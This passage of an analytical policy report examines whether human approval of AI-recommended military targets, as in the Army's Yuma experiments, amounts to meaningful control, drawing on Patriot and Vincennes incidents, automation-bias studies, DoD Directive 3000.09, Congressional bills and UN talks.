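The US Navy F/A-18 case was stranger. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was launched, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect added an approval point, because nothing could fire until a person returned the launchers to ready.

Then radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the officer had unknowingly approved an engagement, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker found the F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

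Hawley traced the crews' behavior to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. The system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 encouraged confidence in it. Units drilled routines instead of practicing difficult judgments, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions.

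Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person sits at the controls. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

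### The USS Vincennes in 1988

Researchers sometimes compare Patriot with the *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues call the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under stress.

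The official investigation doesn't support that version. In an endorsement included in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had collected accurate data but that the Navy had never advertised it as able to identify a type of aircraft. People still had to do that, so the crew had no correct identification from the system to reject.

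The crew misread or misreported what the system had recorded. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor picked up a military identification signal and reported that the plane was an F-14 fighter. The operator had to move the equipment's range setting by hand to follow the target, so the signal may have come from another aircraft near the same airfield. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the label.

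Later, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending as it approached, when it was climbing. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent and less than five minutes after he learned of the possible threat. His ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The chairman doubted that the altitude report alone led the captain to fire.

The mistake persisted after the emergency. In his first public account, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been diving and outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

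So the *Vincennes* is better evidence that people see what they expect to see than that they distrust machines. It is still a useful contrast to Patriot, because it shows that mistaken shootdowns can happen even when people do the identifying. Accurate data on a screen also does little good if nobody reads it correctly. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large display whether a contact was climbing or descending.

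In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also compare Army and Navy air defense. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and they recommend better training, design and procedures. The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases both support that advice, though for different reasons.

### What do serving officers think of AI?

Cadets have not yet commanded anyone in war, so evidence from serving officers would be more valuable, but there is little of it. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they call for similar tests with sergeants, mid-career officers and the other services.

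Earlier work is about attitudes to AI. In 2025, Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment on trust in AI in the US military. Participants in such experiments judge hypothetical options whose features the researcher varies, which shows what makes a system seem trustworthy to them. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had also studied US cadets' attitudes to AI in future wars. According to Kahn and colleagues, the military respondents in this research trust AI in theory but have conservative views about how to use and oversee it.

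This is mildly reassuring, since people who believe in oversight are presumably more willing to do it. The West Point cadets held similarly mixed views. They were more excited about AI than the public was, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it is more accurate than humans.

But attitudes may not predict much about how people act when reviewing recommendations. In the West Point regression, a person's general trust in AI had no significant effect on whether they followed wrong advice. An officer can want careful oversight and still accept a bad recommendation when ten more are waiting. Studies of trust can't show how many errors officers would catch, because their participants don't have to catch any.

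### Does the West Point result apply to weapon pairing?

The cadets' low error rate is the best evidence that officers might resist a machine's mistakes. Applying it to the Army's sensor-to-shooter software requires several inferences, most of which make the result less reassuring.

The most important difference is that cadets looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before they received the AI's, while at Yuma the software had already labeled the target and picked a gun before an operator made any judgment. People tend to stay with the answer they start from. Cadets started from their own, and the survey reminded them of it before they could switch. An approver who starts from the machine's answer would tend to stay with that instead.

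Cadets also had to look at the evidence to do the task, whereas operators at Yuma could approve a shot without opening an image. The gunners at Yuma did see their targets, but only after the software had aimed the gun, so they too started with a target already selected.

The advice also differed, because in the experiment it was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two answers. No army would field targeting software that inaccurate. The cadets also got no feedback during the ten rounds, so they could not build trust by seeing a long run of correct answers. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate aids, an approver who had watched hundreds of good recommendations would be more likely than the cadets to miss a bad one.

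The kind of question also differs. Respondents could tell friend from enemy by looking at the picture, at least in the easier rounds. An operator can't see the best weapon for a target in a picture, because it depends on range, ammunition, terrain and what other units need. The harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, are probably a closer match, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of their analysis of automation bias because respondents had no way to check the advice. In the nine-country study, people switched their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

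Choosing the wrong weapon for a target is usually less serious than choosing the wrong target. If FIRESTORM recommends the second-best howitzer, the Army may waste a few shells or lose a little time. Approving the weapon and the target's identification with the same click is dangerous because an operator who is thinking about which gun should fire may not check whether the target has been identified correctly.

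The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is a closer comparison than the cadets in most respects. The computer gave its classification first, the crew had about a minute, and the equipment that would have shown them the wider airspace had not arrived. But they were defending themselves against what looked like an incoming missile, so they had a stronger reason to fire quickly than an approver at a map usually has. They were also trained on a system they believed in, while the cadets had no history with theirs.

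The Army's approvers do have one advantage over the cadets, who worked alone. Approvers work in a team, and in Maven an analyst reviews the image before anyone decides to strike. An analyst who judged the image without first seeing the software's label would be in much the same position as a cadet. But in the exercises that Probasco watched, the analysts reviewed images that an algorithm had already highlighted.

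Approvers may also find it hard to learn from their mistakes. When a shell hits the spot the software chose, the strike looks successful on the screen, even if another gun would have been better or the vehicle was a decoy. Unless someone later checks what was there, each such strike gives the approver another reason to trust the next recommendation.

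## Does US policy require a person to approve each target?

US policy does not require a person to approve each target. People approved targets at Yuma, and later with Maven, because the Army and its commanders chose to have them do so. The Defense Department's rule is looser than that practice and leaves most of the details to whoever designs and uses the weapon.

### Directive 3000.09

The rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012, so the 2020 experiments ran under an earlier version. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, wrote that the 2023 version did not radically change the policy. The current definitions are therefore a fair guide to the policy in 2020.

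The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This category includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, such as the Phalanx in its automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control of the decision to select. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so even a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need separate approval for each vehicle. The operator can't select a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

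Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", but it requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and the services must certify that they have trained those operators to exercise such judgment. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for more input. But the directive doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or list what an operator must look at before deciding.

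Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

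Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment rather than people. Murray drew a similar line between machines and people as targets in 2021, but wanted a human in every decision to use lethal force on a person. Under the directive, the Pentagon could approve an autonomous weapon that attacks people.

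The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon and only sets out when one needs extra scrutiny, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many inside the department had mistakenly believed it prohibited autonomous weapons.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

*Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a March 2026 Congressional Research Service note for members of Congress, gives the clearest official explanation of the key phrase. According to the note, a weapon can meet the requirement without a human in the loop.

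In this reading, judgment means taking part in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person has to assess the operational environment, decide to deploy the weapon, and determine that its use will be lawful and careful. The weapon can then operate by itself.

For example, a commander might conclude that a stretch of desert contains enemy rocket launchers and no civilians, set boundaries and a time limit, and release a weapon that finds and attacks launchers there. This would satisfy the directive even though nobody approved each launcher, provided the weapon had passed its reviews and the commander had taken appropriate care.

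### Where the Yuma experiment falls

If an operator selected every target at Yuma, the weapons were semi-autonomous and needed no senior review. Accepting a target with a click probably counts as selecting it, because the directive allows software to point out potential targets. Some doubt remains because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", and in the 40-kilometer shot Prometheus had identified the launcher before the operators accepted anything.

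The directive applies only to weapon systems. Prometheus and FIRESTORM probably fall outside it because they make recommendations to people, and Maven probably does too. The hardest case is "slew to cue", in which FIRESTORM's data turned the gun toward the target. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from a general Pentagon dictionary and doesn't explain when software connected to a gun becomes part of the weapon system. It also excludes unguided munitions, so if the howitzer fired ordinary shells, the directive may not have covered that shot.

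The Army might have been able to test, at Yuma, a weapon that chose its own targets without a senior review. The directive requires that review before formal development and before fielding, and its 2023 text excludes experiments from "fielding". Murray had said almost none of the equipment came from an established procurement program. The general standard of human judgment would still have applied, because the directive covers testing.

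So the Army promised more than the directive requires when Murray said that a human would "always" be involved in a lethal decision and Coffman said the Army would not remove the human from the loop. The Army could drop that promise without breaching the directive. A supervised weapon that shoots down drones over a base wouldn't need the senior review, but a howitzer that fired on whatever its software found would need the senior approvals or a waiver, because the system would be autonomous without an operator selecting the targets.

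The approver's click keeps a system in the semi-autonomous category, which avoids senior review, even if the approver has looked at nothing. The department's rules on testing, training and design still apply to semi-autonomous weapons, and good training might well prevent approvals without checking. But a program office that wants to avoid the review has a stronger reason to keep a person in the process than to find out how well that person checks.

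The Minab strike is another example of this gap. If staff chose the coordinates, the Tomahawks flew to a target that people had selected, as the directive requires for semi-autonomous weapons. The mistake was in an old intelligence record, and the officials who told Bloomberg about overreliance on AI were describing Maven, which is not a weapon.

### The department's AI ethics principles

The department's five ethical principles for AI cover its "AI capabilities" in general, so they apply to recommendation software as well as weapons. The Secretary of Defense adopted them on 21 February 2020, about seven months before reporters asked Coffman how the Army was applying them at Yuma.

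| Principle | What it asks for | What is publicly known about Yuma |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Operators approved the recommendations; no reporter recorded what they checked |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Nothing |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods | FIRESTORM's logic was simple, and programmers sat beside operators |
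| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses and goes through testing for them | Programmers rewrote code every night; the Army published no error rate for Prometheus |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off | Operators could presumably decline a recommendation |

Coffman's answer, that a human approved each shot, mainly addresses the first principle. It has little bearing on whether the software was reliable, which matters just as much to an approver who depends on it. An unfinished system is allowed to be unreliable on a test range, and finding its faults was part of the purpose of testing. The reliability principle becomes more demanding when a working headquarters uses the software on real targets.

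The first principle also relies on the word "appropriate", like the directive, and gives no more help with what it means.

### The push for speed in 2026

The Pentagon has since shifted its priorities toward faster adoption of AI. In the department's January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", according to a policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI. The strategy doesn't seem to have replaced the directive, which the Congressional Research Service still described as current policy in March.

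Around the same time, the Pentagon reportedly asked AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

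Congress has passed no law requiring a person to approve each strike, so "all lawful purposes" could include an autonomous weapon that has passed its reviews. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside autonomous weapons.

In early June, Trump directed the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum, probably the same order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09 (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in July that the update would increase the risk to civilians, Small Wars Journal reported. The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued an updated directive.

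### Bills in Congress

So far, Congress has mostly required the Defense Department to keep it informed. A 2023 law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. A later law requires annual reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

The main attempt to go further is the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee approved in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill would write the directive's standard and review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It largely follows a bill by Senators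 Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also uses much of the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026, which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced days earlier.

The Senate bill's wording is stronger than the directive's in one respect, because it would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate judgment, while the directive requires designers only to allow commanders and operators to exercise it. An operator who approved a target without looking at it might meet the directive's requirement but not the bill's.

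The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a separate database would collect failures and near misses. Such records could answer questions that the reports from Yuma leave open, such as what an approver had on the screen, if the department logged enough of the decision.

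The committee still doesn't seem to have wanted a person to approve each target. Supervision and a way to intervene describe a human on the loop, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would make the wording binding, but the phrase does not require a human in the loop. The exception is nuclear weapons, where the bill would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch.

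*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October 2026 the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The House bill calls for updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, but the two chambers would have to agree on one text before any change became law. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include firm limits.

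### Should the standard stay flexible?

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, makes the best case for not requiring a person to approve every target. Deveraux argues that people control an autonomous weapon by designing it, giving it a mission, and choosing when and where to use it, so looking only at the last moments before a strike misses most of that control. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who worked on AI ethics, who wrote that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop."

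Traditional artillery practice gives this argument some support, since the commander approves a target list and standards before anyone has seen a target. In practice, a ship's crew also has no time for discussion when missiles are seconds away, and a drone that needs permission for every target can't attack once the enemy jams its radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stricter rules, concedes that jamming is the strongest case for autonomy.

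However, Deveraux finds that the directive explains how to get a weapon approved but gives commanders little guidance on using it. The monograph proposes training and certifying the staff who plan such missions, setting conditions a commander must meet before launch, restricting targets and situations, and investigating mistakes. The trained staff's planning would then count as the necessary human judgment.

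Critics say the current standard, appropriate human judgment, commits the Pentagon to very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the phrase has no definition and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Tsotniashvili, one of the experts Small Wars Journal interviewed, said that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." Lushenko, who has studied officers' trust in AI, told the same outlet that both this standard and the stricter idea of meaningful human control are open to interpretation.

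In its policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to urgent defense. The minimum is easy to enforce, and it is longer than the 3.6 seconds per decision that one commander would have when making 1,000 decisions an hour. But five seconds is barely enough to open a satellite image and too short to compare it with an older one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision, partly because they lacked information. A minimum time might prevent the fastest rubber-stamping, but a requirement to look at particular evidence would probably help more.

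Deveraux's argument depends on careful planning. In the Iran war, staff had minutes to vet lists of targets, and the Pentagon had cut most of the people who assess civilian harm. If the Pentagon wants to count planning as human judgment, it needs standards for planning at least as firm as the ones it avoids setting for final approval.

The reasons for flexibility are convincing for a ship under missile attack, fairly good for a drone behind enemy jamming, and weak for a building that has stood in the same place for years and is hit on the first morning of a war the United States helped to start. The directive already treats defense against incoming attacks differently from other uses of force. The department could make the same distinction for approval by requiring a person to check recent evidence before a strike on a fixed site, while letting a ship's defensive guns fire without that check.

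## Does approval of this kind amount to meaningful human control?

Campaigners and a number of governments want meaningful human control, a stricter standard than the Pentagon's "appropriate" judgment. Their definitions differ, but all require more than a person's consent. By two of the more careful definitions, the operators who approved FIRESTORM's choices at Yuma met some conditions and failed one. The public record is too incomplete to establish how much the operators knew about the target.

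### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into diplomacy. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces its use as an international principle to a paper the group wrote for a UN meeting of experts in 2014. The group argued that the law and military practice were already based on the assumption that people control when, where and how they use weapons, and what the effects are.

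The paper also described a person without that control, who "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and had no other information. That person would still count as a human in the loop, and the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such cases.

Several organizations then wrote their own definitions, and DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares four of them. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts, asked for a commander with full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a quick way to break off the attack. In 2017, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) placed more emphasis on limits, such as which targets a weapon may attack and for how long. States have not agreed on any definition. The United States has repeatedly rejected proposals for meaningful human control, and DiNapoli thinks it has sometimes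 interpreted "control" too narrowly, as manual control.

### Two accounts of control

In 2015 Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, and Michael Horowitz proposed three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must have enough information to be sure their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the circumstances. Developers must have tested the weapon, and the military must have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

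This is a fairly lenient test. It is the only one of the four definitions DiNapoli compares that does not require a way to intervene. That makes it easier to apply to artillery, because nobody can recall a fired shell.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on philosophical work about when a person is responsible for an action. They judged the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules instead of a single operator. Under their "tracking" condition, the arrangement must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Under "tracing", an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

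One way to apply tracking is to change a relevant fact and ask whether the outcome would change. Suppose a family is sheltering beside an enemy launcher. If the gun would fire anyway, because nobody looked and no program could detect the family, the system fails the test, even if several people approved the shot. A weapon that reliably held its fire near civilians might pass without anyone approving each shot.

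### What the law requires an approver to know

Horowitz and Scharre's condition about lawfulness depends on what the law of war requires. The main duties are distinction, proportionality and precautions, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these duties as binding.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians. Under the protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are practical steps to reduce harm to civilians, such as choosing a suitable weapon and calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

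Machines can't owe these duties. A UN group of governmental experts provisionally agreed on this in its draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), where it wrote that the law puts obligations on states, warring parties and individuals. So a person has to supply any legal judgment that a target-weapon pairing leaves out.

Pairing a target with a weapon does not involve distinction. FIRESTORM recommended weapons for targets that a person or another program had already labeled as enemy. If a label was wrong, the recommendation would look just as sensible.

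It also seems to leave out proportionality. None of the factors officials named in 2020 concerned civilians. Someone would have to estimate how many civilians a shell might hurt and judge whether destroying the launcher was worth that harm.

Precautions are different because the software itself recommends which weapon to use. Suppose a launcher stands 100 meters from an occupied house, and both a howitzer and a drone with a guided missile can reach it. The howitzer may be ready sooner, but an unguided shell fired from far away can land 100 meters from its aim point. A program that ranks weapons mostly by speed and availability would recommend the howitzer, and an approver who sees only that recommendation may not realize that a safer weapon was available. Unless developers build civilian harm into the ranking, the approver has to ask about the alternatives each time, which is work the program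 was supposed to save.

An army can divide these duties among several people, as the US Army traditionally does. The approver then needs to know which checks others have finished. No reporter at Yuma described FIRESTORM's screen as showing that information, though the Army had little reason to include it on a closed range.

A lawyer could examine the software before anyone uses it, but existing legal reviews were designed for weapons. States that have joined the protocol must review new weapons, and the United States does so as a matter of policy. According to DiNapoli, Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer on the law of war, wrote in 2022 that Prometheus and FIRESTORM are not weapon systems, and thought such software would never get a weapons review. He asked whether the United States should extend legal reviews to AI that informs targeting decisions. Without such a change, weapons law doesn't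 require a lawyer to examine how a program chooses between the howitzer and the missile.

### The Yuma approver, condition by condition

The 40-kilometer shot on 23 September 2020 is the fairest engagement to judge because it is the best documented. In the table, the approver is the operator who accepted FIRESTORM's recommendation, and each of Horowitz and Scharre's conditions is split into parts where the evidence for those parts differs.

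| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was conscious | Met | The cannon fired only after operators clicked |
| The decision was informed | Unknown | Operators could open images; no reporter recorded whether they did |
| The operator knew enough to be sure the shot was lawful | Met, because of the setting | The targets were mockups on a military range |
| Developers had tested the system | Unmet | The software was still changing every night |
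| The Army had trained the operators | Unknown | Nobody reported who they were or how they had prepared |
| The system responded to the relevant reasons (tracking) | Unknown | It weighed tactical factors; nobody described a case with civilians or a wrong label |
| The outcome traces to a person who understood the system (tracing) | Met | Its developers were working beside the operators |

The requirement that the decision be informed is better rated "unknown" than "unmet", because the operators could check by opening the satellite image or looking up at the live video of the range. Either would probably have been enough that day.

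The lawfulness condition was easy to meet at Yuma because anyone there could be sure that shelling a mockup on a closed range was legal, however the software had classified it. In a real war, an operator with the same screen would know much less about whether a strike was lawful, which would depend on whether the object was really a launcher and who was near it.

The system clearly did not meet the testing requirement in Horowitz and Scharre's definition. Programmers were rewriting the code overnight, so an operator might approve recommendations from a somewhat different program each day. The approvals at Yuma therefore did not satisfy the definition as a whole, even if every operator studied every image.

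On tracking, the system responded to some reasons. If the howitzer had been busy or out of range, FIRESTORM would presumably have recommended something else. It is unclear what would have happened if Prometheus had mistaken an ambulance for a launcher, because that depended on whether a person checked.

The tracing condition was easier to satisfy at Yuma than it would be in a working headquarters. The people who understood the software were in the building, and Coffman, who ran the exercise, talked openly about its limits. When an army buys its software from a company, the users may understand only the target and the company may understand only the program. After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

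The gunners who fired at targets they could see came closer to meaningful human control than the operators at the map or anyone else reporters described at Yuma. A gunner looked at the vehicle through the sights and pulled the trigger, so the decision was conscious and at least partly informed.

The operators' approval would fit a stricter definition of meaningful human control less well. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted operators to have enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target and the likely accidental effects of an attack. The Army wanted the whole process at Yuma to take less than 20 seconds, which leaves almost no time for such deliberation.

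### The case against approval as control

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Oliverio reported. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, covered decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting tools.

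Mysyshyn said that the person who makes the final decision may not have enough information, time or ability to challenge the software. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognize a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. A record that somebody pressed the button is evidence for the first row of the table above but is little evidence for the others.

The phrase "human in the loop" has critics within the armed forces. Joe Chapa, the Air Force officer who testified at the hearing and whom Deveraux quotes, published an essay in 2024 titled *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*. DiNapoli objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person does, so even an inattentive person would qualify. He cites three law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who identified nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting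 errors, slowing the machine down and taking the blame. A diagram of the process would show the approver in the same place whichever role they had.

Software can also shape the decision before a person is asked to approve it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), written for the US National Defense University, describes how a person can turn from decision-maker into supervisor as a program takes over ranking and filtering the options. The paper overstates Directive 3000.09, however, in claiming that it mandates human involvement in every engagement. At Yuma, Prometheus reduced a satellite image to a few targets and FIRESTORM reduced the available weapons to one. The operator could then say yes or no.

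Annett and Giordano add that people may judge the results through the same data systems that produced the recommendation. If software mislabels a barn as a command post and the barn then burns, the screen shows a destroyed command post.

Bode, a professor of international relations, argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that putting a person at the end of such a process gives only a "nominal appearance" of meaningful control. Bode distinguishes software that organizes data, software that predicts, and software that proposes a course of action. The Yuma chain combined all three. By the time FIRESTORM proposed a gun, Prometheus's prediction about the satellite image had become a symbol on a map, which looked as certain as the symbol for a friendly truck reporting its own location.

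Bode also cites the lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on the biases that lead people to defer to machines. In a 2025 article on targeting software, Dorsey and Bo argued that speed and scale can weaken the human judgment that the law of war depends on. Their concern applies most clearly to precautions, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target means little if the process allows only a few seconds for it.

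Critics also worry about who gets the blame. DiNapoli recounts the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but none of the people responsible for that technology is known to have faced consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An operator who approved a shot at a mislabeled truck would be in a similar position, while the people who trained the recognition software or set the 20-second goal would be less likely to be investigated.

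These arguments show that approval can be empty, but not that it was empty at Yuma. The evidence on over-reliance supports the critics' general worry, though nobody has published figures on how often the Army's approvers accepted a wrong recommendation.

### The case that control starts earlier

American commanders reply that AI supports their strike decisions and does not control them, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. On this view, the operator's approval is the last of many human decisions. Commanders issue rules of engagement, which set out when their forces may fire. They also approve the list of targets worth attacking and decide which sensors to use and where. Someone also decides which algorithm is good enough for operators to use, and that choice may affect more strikes than any single approval.

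DiNapoli makes a careful version of this argument, so his article supports the defenders as well as the critics. He considers human control meaningful if a person can understand a system and shape its outcomes, which he thinks people can do by designing and testing the system, operating it, or overseeing it. If people are less involved in one of these, they must be more involved in another. For instance, the Army's guns that shoot down incoming rockets have a fully automatic mode, and DiNapoli argues that engineers' earlier decisions about what counts as a threat can keep even that mode under human control.

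He also answers the objection that people can't control software that processes more data than they could ever read. He writes that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument to keep an orchestra together. The comparison applies less well to an approver at a map, because a conductor hears wrong notes, while an operator who sees only a symbol and a recommended howitzer has no comparable way to notice errors.

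DiNapoli's trade-off also weakens the case that the approvals at Yuma were meaningful control. Testing was at its weakest there, so by his reasoning the operators should have done more than usual to make up for it, but reporters saw them approve recommendations quickly. The ICRC has doubted whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon picks its own targets.

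The defenders also argue that people made terrible mistakes without this software. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread their instruments and shot down an airliner within a few minutes. More time doesn't guarantee a better result either. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military had followed their car for about eight hours. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

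A fair comparison is therefore between an approver using FIRESTORM and a tired staff with radios and an old map, and the approver could well do better. A shared display of friendly positions might stop a strike that a hurried phone call would have let through. This is a good reason to use such software, but it doesn't show whether a particular click was an informed decision, because a process can make fewer mistakes overall and still give the person in it no real part in the decision.

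Commanders and lawyers also can't decide in advance whether an object in a new satellite image is a launcher. At Yuma, Prometheus made that identification. For people to control the identification, someone has to look at the evidence, or the people who chose Prometheus have to know how often it is wrong and accept that rate. Reporters documented neither in September 2020.

Human control can be meaningful even if a person does not always study every image. A quick approval could be part of a meaningful decision about isolated launchers in open desert if the Army had measured the recognition program's errors in those conditions and a commander had judged the error rate acceptable. The same quick approval near a town would not be, unless somebody had measured the errors there too.

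### How the UN talks treat decision support

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but have mostly not addressed recommendation software.

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) contained several rules that would have suited the Yuma experiments. It said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep weapons within the law. It also asked states to test weapons realistically, provide understandable screens, train the people who use the weapons and take measures against automation bias.

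But the draft covered only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, so a system that waits for a person to approve each shot seems to fall outside it. This is odd given the concern about automation bias, which is a problem mainly when a person has to act on a machine's advice.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description does not specify how much intervention is enough. If a click counts as intervention, an army could keep a system outside the definition by adding an approval step, much as the click keeps a weapon in the Pentagon's semi-autonomous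 category.

The definition may still cover more than that. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required a system's parts to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final text only requires them to be "operating together". He describes a network in which one sensor captures data, an analytical engine processes it and a weapon receives the output, which is close to what the Army built at Yuma. The parts of such a network might then need the legal review that Meier thought they would never get.

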